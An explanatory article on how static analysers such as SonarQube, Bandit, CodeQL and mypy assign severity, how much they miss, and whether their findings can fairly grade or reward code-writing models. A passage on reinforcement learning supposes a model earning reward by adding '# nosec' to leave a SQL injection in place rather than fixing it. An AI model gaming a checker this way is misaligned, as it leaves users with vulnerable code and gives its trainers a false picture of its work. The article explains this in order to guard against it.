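# Static-analysis severity scores as a grade or reward for code-generating models

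## What static analysers report and how they assign severity

A static analyser inspects source code or bytecode without running it and reports where the code breaks a rule. Each rule describes one pattern or property, such as a database query built from untrusted input. Each reported violation is called a finding, though tools also use the words alert, warning and issue. Most tools give every finding a severity, a rank such as blocker, major or minor. Programmers have long used analysers to catch mistakes before release. SonarQube, from the company Sonar, covers many languages. Semgrep searches code for patterns, Bandit reports security flaws in Python, Pylint checks Python for errors and style, mypy checks Python types, and GitHub's CodeQL traces how data moves through a program.

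Language models now write a great deal of code, and analysers' findings have new uses as a result. Some researchers count findings to compare code by different authors. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues ran SonarQube's default Python rules on solutions from GPT-4o and from human programmers. Others give the findings to a model as feedback while it works, or turn them into a training signal. All these uses assume that fewer and milder findings mean better code. Whether that is true depends on which defects the rules can detect, what a severity rank measures, and whether a model can lower the count without improving the program.

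### One function and three kinds of rule

The Python function below, adapted from an example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, fetches a user's record for a web page. The web framework takes `username` from the URL that the visitor typed.

```python
def show_user(request, username):
    name = username.strip()
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'"
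    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

The function has a serious flaw called SQL injection. SQL, the language of database queries, encloses text in quotation marks, so a visitor who types a quotation mark into the address can end the name early and have the database treat the rest as part of the command. The flaw is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. Analysers print CWE numbers beside their findings so that users can match one tool's rules with another's. The usual fix is to pass the name to `execute` as a separate parameter and let the database library do the quoting.

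An analyser can find the flaw from the code's syntax. Bandit parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure, and runs its rules on the tree's nodes. The third line becomes an assignment with a concatenation beneath it. The rule for this flaw, *B608*, matches strings that resemble SQL and are part of a string-building operation. Bandit reports the third line with medium severity and low confidence. If the programmer had built the string inside the call to `execute`, the confidence would be medium.

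Semgrep's basic patterns work at the same depth and look like code. For example, `os.system(...)` matches every call to that function. Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) shows that Semgrep's text mode also matches commented-out calls, while its Python mode ignores them because it parses the code.

A syntax tree does not record where a value comes from, so B608 still matches the third line if `name` is a constant that the programmer typed two lines earlier, in which case nobody can attack it. The rule also misses a variant that GitHub lists as vulnerable, where the programmer passes the name as a parameter but puts quotation marks around the placeholder by hand. Semgrep's documentation gives a similar example, a pattern that matches both insecure and harmless uses of the old hashing functions MD5 and SHA-1.

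A type checker such as mypy instead infers a type for each variable, usually from the first value assigned to it, and reports operations that the types do not allow. Suppose the programmer had typed `split` instead of `strip` on the second line. Then `name` would be a list of words, and the function would crash on every request because Python cannot join a list to a string. By default mypy would not report this error, because it does not check functions without type annotations. mypy's *Common issues and solutions* illustrates this with almost the same mistake. If the programmer changes the first line to read `username: str`, mypy reports the error. It does not report the injection in either case, because text from a stranger and text from the programmer have the same type.

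CodeQL analyses code more deeply, using a graph of how values move through a program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that the nodes are expressions that hold values at run time, and that an edge joins two nodes if data may pass from one to the other. A security rule specifies sources, where untrusted data enter the program, and sinks, the dangerous functions that such data should not reach. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* gives web request parameters as an example of a source and the database call `execute` as an example of a sink. In `show_user` the path runs from `username` to `name`, from `name` to `query`, and from `query` into `execute`. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, but `strip` and the concatenation both produce new strings, so the rule uses taint tracking, which adds edges for values derived from untrusted ones. If the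 name were a constant, there would be no source and the rule would report nothing.

### Why every analyser makes errors

Deeper analysis reduces some kinds of error but cannot eliminate all errors. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

If the function in the example ran a long calculation before calling `execute`, the injection could happen only if the calculation finished. An analyser that judged every such function correctly could therefore decide whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation. So an analyser that always stops with a verdict must be wrong about some programs, either reporting flaws that cannot occur or missing flaws that can.

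An analyser can catch every flaw within its scope by reporting whatever it cannot rule out, but it will then raise many false alarms. It can avoid false alarms by reporting only what it can prove, but it will then miss many flaws. Most industrial tools accept some of both errors, because programmers stop reading reports with too many false alarms and a thorough analysis of a large program is slow. GitHub's documentation lists further obstacles: the source of library functions may be unavailable, some call targets are known only at run time, and two variables can refer to the same object, so that one write changes both. The analyser misses a flaw where the graph lacks an edge, and it can report a flaw that doesn't exist where the graph has an edge that no real execution follows.

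GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.2 (2026-04-15)* (2026) fixed causes of both missed findings and false alarms in a mature tool. It corrected the handling of certain Python imports, which had hidden real data flows. It also stopped one Java rule from reporting ordinary bounds checks as dangerous arithmetic, and another from flagging modern elliptic-curve cryptography as potentially weak.

Precision is the share of findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the analyser reports. If a program has 20 defects and an analyser produces 10 findings, 8 of them real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Some studies count flagged programs instead of single findings. Sonar's precision targets are no false positives among bugs and code smells, and more than 80% true positives among vulnerabilities.

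Recall is harder to measure because an analyser's output does not show what it missed. Measuring it requires an independent oracle, which is a check of correctness or security that does not use the analyser under study. The oracle can be a set of tests, a working attack or an expert's judgement. Code on which an analyser reports nothing is analyser-clean only for that tool and the rules enabled in that run, and those rules cover only some kinds of flaw. The default suite of CodeQL 2.25.2 ran 492 security rules, which covered 166 CWE types; an extended suite added 135 rules and 35 types.

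### Types and severities in SonarQube

SonarQube sorts its rules by type, ranks them by severity and condenses the findings into letter grades. Researchers who grade models use all three. Vulnerability rules cover code that an attacker could exploit. Bug rules cover code that is demonstrably or probably wrong, and their findings are called reliability findings. The remaining rules cover code smells, also called maintainability findings, where the code may work but is harder to read or change than it should be.

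Until recently, Sonar also reported security hotspots, which were sensitive pieces of code for a human to review and carried no severity. Sonar is phasing hotspots out, and in version 2026.5 the rules that used to raise them raise vulnerabilities instead. The same program can therefore show more vulnerabilities after an upgrade.

Sonar's staff set a rule's severity by imagining the worst thing that could reasonably follow from breaking it, then judging whether the impact and likelihood of that outcome are each high or low. The last column of the table gives the letter grade a program gets if its worst finding has that severity.

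| Older name | Newer name | Impact | Likelihood | Reliability or security rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker | Blocker | high | high | E |
| Critical | High | high | low | D |
| Major | Medium | low | high | C |
| Minor | Low | low | low | B |
| Info | Info | none expected | not assessed | A (newer scheme) |

Sonar defines high impact differently for each type of issue. For a bug, it considers whether the worst case could crash the application or corrupt stored data. A bug that makes a program display the wrong total does neither, so by this test it can rank no higher than major, however much the total matters to the user. For a vulnerability, Sonar considers whether it could cause significant damage to the owner's assets or users. For a code smell, Sonar judged whether it could lead a maintainer to introduce a bug later, according to Campbell's *We Are Adjusting Rules Severities*.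 A code smell in a working program can therefore rank higher than a bug in a broken one, and adding up "criticals" across types mixes different kinds of harm.

The meanings of SonarQube's severity labels have also changed. Campbell, then Sonar's community manager, explains that before SonarQube 5.6 the company could draw attention to bugs and vulnerabilities only by ranking them high, so it rated all of them blocker or critical and gave no other issues those ratings. Sonar then re-graded every rule. The earlier definitions still appear in research. *The Technical Debt Dataset* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) describes major and minor issues as flaws that hurt developers' productivity a lot or a little, and gives SQL injection as an example of a critical issue. A count of major findings under those definitions covers only flaws that hurt productivity, while a count under the present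 table can include bugs.

SonarQube 2026.5 offers two schemes for assigning severity. In the older one, *Standard Experience*, each rule has one type and one severity, chosen for the quality it harms most. In the newer one, *Multi-Quality Rule (MQR) mode*, a rule can affect security, reliability and maintainability at once, with a separate severity for each. Sonar presents the older scheme as a continuation for customers on version 9.9 and earlier.

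Severities do not always translate exactly between the schemes. In a thread on Sonar's forum, *Mapping of Standard Experience Mode (old) to Multi-Quality Rule (MQR) Mode*, a staff member confirmed that, for rules defined only in the old terms, the company at first mapped blocker to high and info to low so that users would not suddenly see many new blockers. Under that mapping, breaking a blocker-level bug rule gives a program an E in Standard Experience mode but a D in MQR mode. If a study reports SonarQube grades without naming the version and mode, readers cannot tell which grade such a bug would have received.

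### Severity belongs to the rule

In all of these schemes, people assign a severity to each rule in advance, and every new finding inherits it before anyone has looked at the program. `show_user` gets the same severity in a hospital's public website, where an attacker could read patients' records, as in a student's exercise with three invented users. SonarQube lets users with the right permissions set a custom severity on a rule. In Semgrep, the rule's author assigns both the severity and a confidence level, which describes how well the pattern avoids false alarms.

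Static analysers can rate the same flaw differently. Bandit gives SQL injection medium severity, while CodeQL gives it a security score of 8.8. GitHub divides CodeQL's numerical scale into low, medium, high and critical. GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning* (2021) introduced these levels.

Severity scores also change between releases. In the April 2026 release, GitHub raised the score of its rules on cross-site scripting (an attack that plants hostile script in a web page) from 6.1 to 7.8 in most of the languages it covers, which moved them from medium to high. It lowered the scores of several rules on forged log entries by the same amount. These changes altered the severity profile of any project with such findings, even if its code stayed the same, and could have changed any ranking of models based on those profiles.

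A severity rank fixed in advance can still be accurate on average if higher-ranked findings lead to more trouble across many programs. Testing this requires evidence from project histories. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) reports many incongruities in the types and severities that SonarQube assigns.

### From findings to letter grades

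SonarQube rates a whole program from A to E, using two different methods. The reliability and security ratings depend only on the worst finding, as in the table above. A program with ninety minor bugs and nothing worse gets a B, but one blocker would lower it to an E.

The maintainability rating is a ratio. Each rule carries an estimate, in minutes, of the work needed to repair a violation, and the sum over all maintainability findings is the technical debt. Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics* divides this sum by the estimated cost of writing the program:

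debt ratio = repair minutes / (30 minutes × lines of code)

The 30 minutes per line is a default that an administrator can change. A ratio of up to 5% gets an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C, up to 50% a D, and above 50% an E. In Sonar's own example, a program of 63,987 lines with 122,563 minutes of debt has a ratio of 6.4%, so it gets a B.

A program of 1,000 lines has a notional development cost of 30,000 minutes, so it can have close to 1,500 minutes of debt and still be rated A for maintainability. If it has 250 code smells that each take five minutes to fix, its debt is 1,250 minutes, or 4.2% of the development cost, and its maintainability rating is A. If it also has one bug, of blocker severity, its reliability rating is E. Fixing that bug raises the reliability rating to A, even if all 250 smells remain.

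Severity does not affect the maintainability rating. A blocker code smell that takes five minutes to fix counts as much as a minor one that takes the same time.

The A band is wide enough to include all nine web applications analysed in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026). Three services that build whole applications from a plain-language description (Lovable, v0 and Replit) each produced three versions of the same wildlife-tracking app. With the default of 30 minutes per line, the repair times and line counts give debt ratios between 0.10% and 1.06%, which slightly overstate the debt because the repair times include a few bugs. All nine would therefore earn an A, even though the worst carried ten times as much debt per line as the best and, on average, about 60% of the lines in the Replit versions were duplicates. The grade cannot rank applications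 that all earn an A, which is one reason researchers often count findings per thousand lines instead.

### Silencing a finding, and learning from a reward

The number of findings can fall because a programmer fixed the code or because they suppressed the warnings. Nearly every tool accepts a suppression marker, which is a comment or annotation that turns off reporting for a stretch of code. Examples include `NOSONAR` in SonarQube, `# nosec` in Bandit, `# noqa` in several Python style checkers, and `# type: ignore` in mypy.

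Suppression markers are sometimes justified. mypy's *Type inference and type annotations* describes a web framework that now accepts a number where it used to require text, though its published annotations still give the type as text. mypy reports an error on a call that passes a number, even though the call is correct, so a marker with a short explanation is sensible. A marker can suppress one error code on a line and leave the others active, while a single comment at the top of a file can make mypy ignore every error in that file.

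Some ways of silencing an analyser leave no marker. If a programmer gives a variable the type `Any`, mypy permits every operation on it. In the version of `show_user` with the mistaken `split`, deleting the annotation `: str` from the first line removes the error message, but the function still crashes on every request.

This matters more when the count of findings is used to train the model that writes the code. Reinforcement learning trains a model from scores instead of from examples to copy. The model writes one or more programs for a task, a separate procedure computes a number for each program, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write programs like the low-scoring ones. After many repetitions, the model tends to write whatever gets a high reward. An analyser reward is a reward computed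 from an analyser's findings, for instance by subtracting points for each finding according to its severity.

The training algorithm receives only the score, not the reason for it. Suppose the reward falls with every Bandit finding, and the model produces two new versions of `show_user`. One passes the name as a parameter, which removes the injection vulnerability. The other adds `# nosec` to the third line, and a visitor can still attack the database. Bandit reports no injection in either, so both earn the same reward and training encourages both equally. Raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A trainer can prevent this particular form of it by setting Bandit's `--ignore-nosec` option, which makes Bandit disregard the `# nosec` markers.

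## Which defects analysers miss: tests against known bugs

An analyser can miss defects even when nobody has silenced a finding. To measure how many, researchers run analysers on programs with bugs already found by other means. Many use Defects4J, a public collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, it contains the faulty version of the program, the repaired version, and at least one test that fails on the faulty version and serves as the independent oracle.

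Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran Google's Error Prone, Facebook's Infer, and SpotBugs (the successor to FindBugs) on an extended version of the collection, with 594 bugs from 15 projects. Together, the three detectors found 27 of the bugs, or about 4.5%.

### Matching warnings to bugs

An analyser can flag the faulty line for a reason unrelated to the bug, such as a badly named variable, so someone has to check whether a warning is about the bug. Habib and Pradel began with two automatic filters. One kept warnings close to the lines that the repair changed, and the other kept warnings that appeared for the faulty version but not the repaired one. They then read each candidate and counted it only if it described the bug.

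The tools would have looked much better if nobody had read the warnings. Tomassi and Rubio-González (2021), in *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors*, applied the same two filters to another set of Java bugs. Only 30 of 211 matches by position and 24 of 95 disappearing warnings concerned the bug.

Earlier work by Ferdian Thung and colleagues had produced far more favourable results. They compared the warnings of FindBugs, JLint and PMD with the repaired lines of 200 defects from three Java programs. According to Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, the results showed that the tools might detect between 35% and 95% of the defects. A warning on the right line is weak evidence that a programmer would have learned of the bug from it, so the 4.5% figure is a better guide to how many bugs programmers would learn about from the tools.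 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe that published results on real bugs conflict and depend on the benchmark and matching method.

A later test gave results as poor as Habib and Pradel's. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) measured SpotBugs and Infer by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On Defects4J, SpotBugs scored 7.1% and Infer 3.1%. On a second collection of bugs, Bugs.jar, SpotBugs scored 5.4%.

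Habib and Pradel also examined bugs that the detectors had missed. A variant of an existing rule would have caught some of them. Others were specific to the program's subject and matched no pattern the tools looked for. Mehrpour and LaToza report that most of the misses broke rules that hold only within one project. A date library that mishandles a change of time zone, for example, consists of ordinary arithmetic, so nothing in the structure of the code looks suspicious.

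The low figure is partly due to how bugs end up in Defects4J. Each one got past its author and into the project's history, and many open-source projects already run analysers on new code, so bugs that analysers catch easily were less likely to be included. A language model's first draft hasn't been checked in this way, and an analyser may well find a larger share of its mistakes. Once the model has repaired everything the analyser reported, however, the remaining bugs are again ones that analysis missed.

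### Bugs in a single statement

Analysers might do better on small slips than on faults that require knowledge of time zones. Karampatsis and Sutton (2020), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, searched the histories of 1,000 popular Java projects and found 153,652 bug fixes that changed only one statement. A third of these fitted at least one of 16 simple templates. In the most common template, the programmer had used the wrong variable. The next most common mistakes were calling the wrong function and using the wrong number. Others included swapped arguments, flipped true/false values and wrong comparison operators.

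They then ran SpotBugs, set to report even its least confident warnings, and counted a bug as found if the tool reported anything on the bug's line. SpotBugs flagged about 12% of the bugs but produced more than 200 million warnings. Karampatsis and Sutton estimate that a developer would have to read hundreds of thousands of warnings for each bug located. They add that the true recall is lower than 12%, because a warning on the right line may not be about the bug. If as few of these matches held up under a manual check as the position-based matches in Tomassi and Rubio-González's study, recall would fall to about 2%, though that rate may not apply to a different set of bugs.

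The dataset is rough. The researchers recognised repairs by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmers' notes, which proved right for 94 of 100 sampled changes. Some of the bugs are in test code, and nobody has graded the bugs for severity. But the templates show why a bug's small size doesn't make it easier to detect. All the faulty statements compile. If a programmer mixes up two whole-number variables called `width` and `height`, the types agree and the syntax is normal, so recognising the mistake requires knowing what the programmer meant.

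### Bugs for which the rules exist

Analysers have a much better chance of finding null-pointer errors, which occur when a program crashes because it uses a variable that should hold an object but holds nothing. The fault is the same in every program, analysers can look for it without knowing the program's purpose, and specialised tools for it have existed for years. Tomassi and Rubio-González collected 102 of these errors from 42 Java projects, each with a test that triggers the crash, and ran five tools on them, three of which look only for null-pointer errors.

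The tools together found 30 of the 102 bugs. Eradicate, a type checker from the makers of Infer, found 20. The Checker Framework's nullness checker found 11, Infer 10, and NullAway 5. SpotBugs found 9 when set to report more warnings and 4 when set to report fewer. The tools produced 567,377 null-pointer warnings on the faulty and repaired versions of the programs.

SpotBugs can miss an error even when it has the right rule. In all nine bugs it found, the method already contained a check for the missing object, but one path through the method bypassed it. SpotBugs used the check as evidence that the object could be missing. Where the programmer had never thought of that possibility, there was no check to use, and SpotBugs did not follow values far enough across methods to detect the error without one. Other misses came from code in outside libraries and from reflection, a technique by which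 a program chooses at run time which method to call.

Programmers can supply the missing evidence by adding annotations that state whether a value may be null. The researchers used a development environment to infer about 200,000 such annotations for 40 of the programs, chosen at random, and the tools then found three more bugs. The gain was modest, but the development environment had guessed the annotations from the code, and a programmer who knew the intended behaviour could have written better ones.

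Security flaws in C programs are another favourable case for analysers, since C's memory errors are a classic target. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested one commercial and five free analysers on 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities in real programs totalling 1.15 million lines. It used four definitions of detection, from lenient to strict.

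| What counts as detection | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| A finding in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A finding of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| A finding in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A finding of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The best single tool was the commercial one. Combining tools raised recall, but it also increased the share of flagged functions by 15 percentage points. Flawfinder, which mostly looks for calls to dangerous functions, found about as many vulnerabilities under the lenient definitions as CodeQL, which uses a data-flow graph. That comparison puts CodeQL at a disadvantage because it failed to finish on one group of programs after two weeks and so scored zero on their 59 vulnerabilities. The tools also dated from 2018 to 2020.

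Recall varied by type of flaw. The analysers did best on memory errors and on missing checks for exceptional conditions. Of the 19 vulnerabilities that involved faulty control flow or unvalidated input, they found two when a warning had to name the right class of flaw to count. Lipp and colleagues contrast their results with those from synthetic benchmarks, whose makers plant bugs, typically by altering one instruction. Infer had detected 79% of vulnerabilities on average in one such benchmark. Recall on planted bugs therefore poorly predicts recall on real ones.

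At these rates, a clean report is weak evidence that a program is sound. Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs contain one bug each, and the analyser never raises a false alarm. With a recall of 4.5%, it flags about 23 of the faulty programs and passes the other 977 programs, of which 477 are faulty. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a program is faulty only from 50% to 49%. With a recall of 53%, the best single tool's result on the C vulnerabilities under the most lenient definition, the chance falls to 32%. False alarms would weaken the evidence further, because the analyser would pass fewer of the sound programs.

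### Faults in the rules themselves

An analyser may miss a bug because it has no rule for it or because the rule it has fails. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) selected 350 errors from the public issue trackers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, all of which the tools' developers had confirmed and fixed. In 80 of these, a rule had missed a violation, and in the other 270 it had flagged correct code.

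Twenty-one cases, 6% of the total, came from a flaw in the rule's written specification. For example, PMD's rule against managing threads by hand in certain server programs wrongly banned one of Java's standard interfaces because PMD's developers had misunderstood it. Nine more cases occurred because the rule's code did not match a correct specification. Another 101 occurred because the analyser did not handle some language feature or library. This last group will keep growing as languages change, and code in a newer style can receive a worse or better report than equivalent code in an older one.

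The sample contains 100 false alarms and only three misses for SonarQube, but it probably undercounts misses. A user who gets a false alarm sees it and may complain, while a user whose bug goes unreported usually has no reason to suspect the analyser. The researchers' own search supports this explanation. They automatically generated test programs to look for wrong verdicts, and 12 of the 14 errors they found were misses.

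SpotBugs's developers had rejected some reports because the program that triggered the error was unrealistic, in that a human was unlikely to have written it. That was a sensible use of their time when humans wrote nearly all code, but models may write code differently, and nobody tuned these rules to model-written code.

### False alarms and disagreement between tools

Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, ran SonarQube, Better Code Hub, Coverity Scan, FindBugs, PMD and CheckStyle on 47 Java projects and checked by hand whether the warnings were correct. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, ranged from 18% for the worst tool to 86% for the best. Sonar aims for no false positives among bugs and code smells, which would require higher precision than any of the six tools achieved.

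A tool can have high precision without being useful for finding bugs. CheckStyle mostly enforces coding conventions, such as rules about spaces, which are easy to apply correctly because they only require looking at the text of the code. Warnings about null pointers depend on what the program will do when it runs, so they will often be wrong, but a single correct one may be more useful than many about spaces.

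The tools also disagreed. SonarQube's rules covered most of the kinds of problem that the other five could detect, but when the researchers compared findings line by line, they saw little or no agreement. Habib and Pradel had likewise found that their three detectors mostly caught different bugs. This is a reason for users to run several tools, but it makes ranking models harder, because a model that comes first under one analyser might not do so under another, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either ranking. The six-tool study used SonarQube 6.7 and projects from a collection released in 2013, so its precision figures may be out of date. The disagreement is less likely to have changed, because each company chooses its own rules.

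### What no rule can know

Some defects are out of reach for any rule that reads only the code. Suppose a shop's specification promises 10% off orders of 100 dollars or more, and a programmer writes this function:

```python
def discount(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.10
    return 0
```

A customer who spends exactly 100 dollars gets nothing. The comparison should be `>=`. A style checker may report that the function lacks a description, but no general rule applies to the comparison. The types are right, every line can run, and no untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation.

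A cleverer rule would not help, because the code doesn't show what the program ought to do. The same function would be correct for a second shop that gives its discount on orders of *more than* 100 dollars. An analyser that reads only the code must return the same verdict for both shops, so it is wrong about one of them. This limit differs from Rice's theorem, which concerns the difficulty of predicting what a program will do, since this function's behaviour is completely predictable. A single test that checks that `discount(100)` equals 10 finds the bug because its author had read the specification.

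Other boundary errors make the code inconsistent with itself, as when a loop runs one step past the end of a list, so an analyser can in principle detect them. Tools often miss even these. *Using Distributed Representation of Code for Bug Detection* (2019) tested SpotBugs, PVS-Studio and IntelliJ's analyser on such off-by-one errors. SpotBugs and IntelliJ missed them even where the code stated the array's size. PVS-Studio caught one of these, and all three tools missed another example.

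The table sorts common classes of missed defect by why analysers miss them. "In principle" means the code does not contain the information needed to detect the defect. "For want of a rule" means an analyser could catch the defect with a new rule or deeper analysis.

| Class of defect | Example | Why analysers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic or boundary | The discount starts above 100 instead of at 100 | In principle, unless the code contradicts itself |
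| Misread or missing requirement | The program never notifies the user of an important event | In principle |
| Wrong algorithm | A route planner always goes to the nearest next stop, though the task was to find the shortest tour | In principle |
| Missing authorisation | Any visitor can open any customer's invoice by changing the number in the address | For want of a rule, once somebody has stated who may see what |
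| Configuration and deployment | The program connects to the test database in production | Mostly for want of a rule; in principle if the right value is recorded nowhere |
| Concurrency | Two requests both see one ticket left, and both sell it | Mostly for want of deeper analysis |
| Performance at scale | A page sends one database query for each customer in a list | For want of a rule for the pattern; in principle for whether the delay matters |
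| Design across files | A new function repeats one that exists in another module | For want of a rule for copies and forbidden dependencies; in principle for whether the division makes sense |

The function `show_user`, which looks up a user by the name in a web address, also belongs in the fourth row. Even after the programmer fixes the injection, any visitor can type another person's name and read that person's record. The same code does what it should in a public staff directory but causes a breach on a hospital's website. An analyser can enforce a rule that every function returning a patient's record must first call the hospital's permission check, but somebody has to decide on that rule and write it down.

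Analysers have rules for concurrency, but these cover only some concurrency defects. In the null-pointer study, Infer issued 6,742 warnings about thread safety, but Infer, SpotBugs and Eradicate all missed the null-pointer errors that involved concurrency. To catch the bug in the ticket example, an analyser would have to detect that the check and the sale must happen as a single step and that another request can come between them. For performance, a rule can easily match a query inside a loop, but whether the query does any harm depends on whether the list has ten customers or ten million.

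### How far new rules could go

Mehrpour and LaToza estimate that static analysers could find up to 76% of defects if somebody wrote the right rules. That is much more optimistic than the tests on known bugs would suggest.

The researchers examined 1,323 comments in which code reviewers had asked for changes, from about 400 open-source projects in at least 33 programming languages. For each comment, they formulated a rule that the code had broken, then decided what type of tool could check it. For example, one reviewer wanted a method moved to another file. The corresponding rule was that a method which uses only its own arguments and other utility methods belongs in a utility class, and an analyser could check this from the syntax tree. Patterns on the syntax tree accounted for 25.7% of all the defects, style rules for another 25.6%, and more elaborate analyses that trace a program's execution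 for only 4.9%.

The remaining 24% required human judgement. Half were maintainability problems, such as a misleading variable name. Others were behavioural faults. In one, a reviewer thought the program logged an event at the wrong level, given how much the information mattered to users.

The study counts any departure from what a reviewer wanted as a defect, including many that aren't bugs. Style complaints explain only part of the high figure. When the defects assigned to style checkers are left out, about 68% of the rest are still detectable by the study's criteria. Among the defects that the researchers class as faulty implementation, the share is at least 73%, based on the counts they give.

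The estimate depends far more on hindsight. Mehrpour and LaToza wrote each rule after reading the reviewer's complaint, the discussion and often the repair. Even the discount bug could become detectable this way, with a rule that this shop's discount must use `>=`. But whoever wrote that rule would already have to know the specification, and could just as easily write a test. Some rules are more general. The researchers saw that contributors had broken many rules several times within the same set of changes, though they could not measure how often the rules would apply elsewhere.

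Mehrpour and LaToza also did not run the rules. A rule that catches the defect it targets may also flag a hundred correct places, and the 76% doesn't account for that. Sorting the comments took considerable judgement. When two researchers independently assigned 70 comments to types of tool, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The categories are broad, and include tools that check build settings and tools that measure how much of a program its tests cover. Mehrpour and LaToza call the 76% an upper bound and concede that some of the analyses it assumes may be impossible to build.

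The results also depend on how the defects were found. Reviewers find what a person can notice by reading, which probably favours problems visible in the text. Defects4J holds bugs that people missed when reading the code and that a test later exposed. Part of the gap between 4.5% and 76% must come from this difference, and no new analyser rule would remove that part.

The estimate is still good evidence that analysers could detect a large part of what they miss if they had the right rules. In an earlier study that Mehrpour and LaToza cite, PMD, an ordinary pattern matcher, could detect 16% of the problems that reviewers had raised, and four new sets of rules added another 17%. But most of the rules in Mehrpour and LaToza's own study were specific to one project, so that project's developers would have to write them. The default Sonar rules that Santa Molison and colleagues used to compare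 GPT-4o with human programmers include no project-specific rules, because Sonar cannot know what each customer's program is for.

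## Whether severity and maintainability ratings predict faults or effort

Tests on known bugs measure what an analyser misses, but not whether the findings it reports matter as much as their severity implies. Learning that requires studying how code fares over time. If code with severe findings has more faults than other code, that association is enough to rank programs. Anyone who hopes to improve a program by removing findings also needs to know whether the findings cause the faults. A finding that never leads to a fault may still make the code slower and more expensive to change, but showing this requires different evidence.

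### Faults and changes in 33 projects

In *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, Lenarduzzi and colleagues ran SonarQube on 726 snapshots of 33 open-source Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, taking a snapshot of each project every 180 days. The snapshots contained 200,893 classes, with a class counted again in each snapshot where it appeared. About half of these classes broke at least one rule.

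Lenarduzzi and colleagues linked faults to code using the SZZ method, which treats a commit (a recorded set of changes) as a repair if its description cites the number of a reported bug. The version-control system Git records which commit last changed each line, so the method can trace the repaired lines back to the commit that probably introduced the fault. They defined a class's fault-proneness as the number of repairs that touched it between two snapshots, divided by its lines of code, and its change-proneness as the number of changes of any kind, also per line.

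The researchers compared classes with and without findings using Cliff's delta. If you pick one class from each group at random, delta is the chance that the class with findings has the higher rate minus the chance that the clean class does. Positive numbers in the table mean higher rates in classes with findings, and zero means no difference. The researchers treated anything below 0.1 as negligible.

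| Classes with at least one such finding | Faults per line | Changes per line |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | 0.066 | 0.101 |
| Critical | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| Major | −0.008 | 0.068 |
| Minor | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Info | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| Bug (any severity) | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Code smell (any severity) | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Vulnerability (any severity) | 0.022 | 0.072 |

Blocker findings had the strongest association with faults, as expected. But info findings, which Sonar expects to do no harm, came second, and they had the strongest association with changes. Classes that broke bug rules, which are meant to identify code that behaves wrongly, were barely more fault-prone than clean classes, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only one of the 36 bug rules that the projects broke was associated with more faults. Two code smell rules were too, including one about where to put a closing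 curly bracket.

Blocker findings may well go with a meaningful increase in faults, even though the effect is labeled "negligible". At least three quarters of the classes had no faults in a given six months, and delta is necessarily small when most comparisons are ties at zero. If 10% of classes with blocker findings had a fault, compared with 3.4% of clean classes, delta would be about 0.066, as in the table, but the risk would be almost three times as high. The evidence is thin, since only seven of the 173 broken rules had blocker severity. Nothing in the table supports the order of the lower ranks.

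Change-proneness is also a poor measure of the effort a change takes. A class may change often because it is hard to get right, or because it is easy to edit and the business keeps asking for new features. The study's formula counts changes in the six months before a snapshot, so some findings may be newer than the changes they are compared with.

### Why an association may not be a cause

A misplaced bracket is unlikely to make a program fail. If code with misplaced brackets also has more faults, something else about the code or its authors probably accounts for both. Such a factor is called a confounder, and the most obvious one in studies of source code is the length of the code.

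If every 100 lines of code contained one finding and produced one unrelated fault per year, a 1,000-line file would have ten of each and a 100-line file would have one. The number of findings would predict the number of faults perfectly, but repairing every finding would not prevent any faults.

Dividing fault counts by lines of code corrects for file size only if faults grow in proportion to length. If a file ten times as long has only five times as many faults, long files will look safer per line. Long files are also more likely to contain at least one finding, so the findings could appear harmless even if some of them cause faults.

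A file's age can distort the comparison in either direction. An old file has had more time to accumulate findings, some from rules that didn't exist when its author wrote it. But users have also had more time to report its faults, and programmers to fix them, so it may now be the most reliable file in the project. Lenarduzzi and colleagues adjusted for length but not age. They note that classes with certain roles, such as those that hold business logic, may change more often regardless of their findings, and they make no claim about cause and effect.

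Developers tend to remove high-severity findings first, so if a blocker is still there after six months, somebody may have examined it and judged it harmless. That would weaken the association between blockers and faults even if the rule were excellent.

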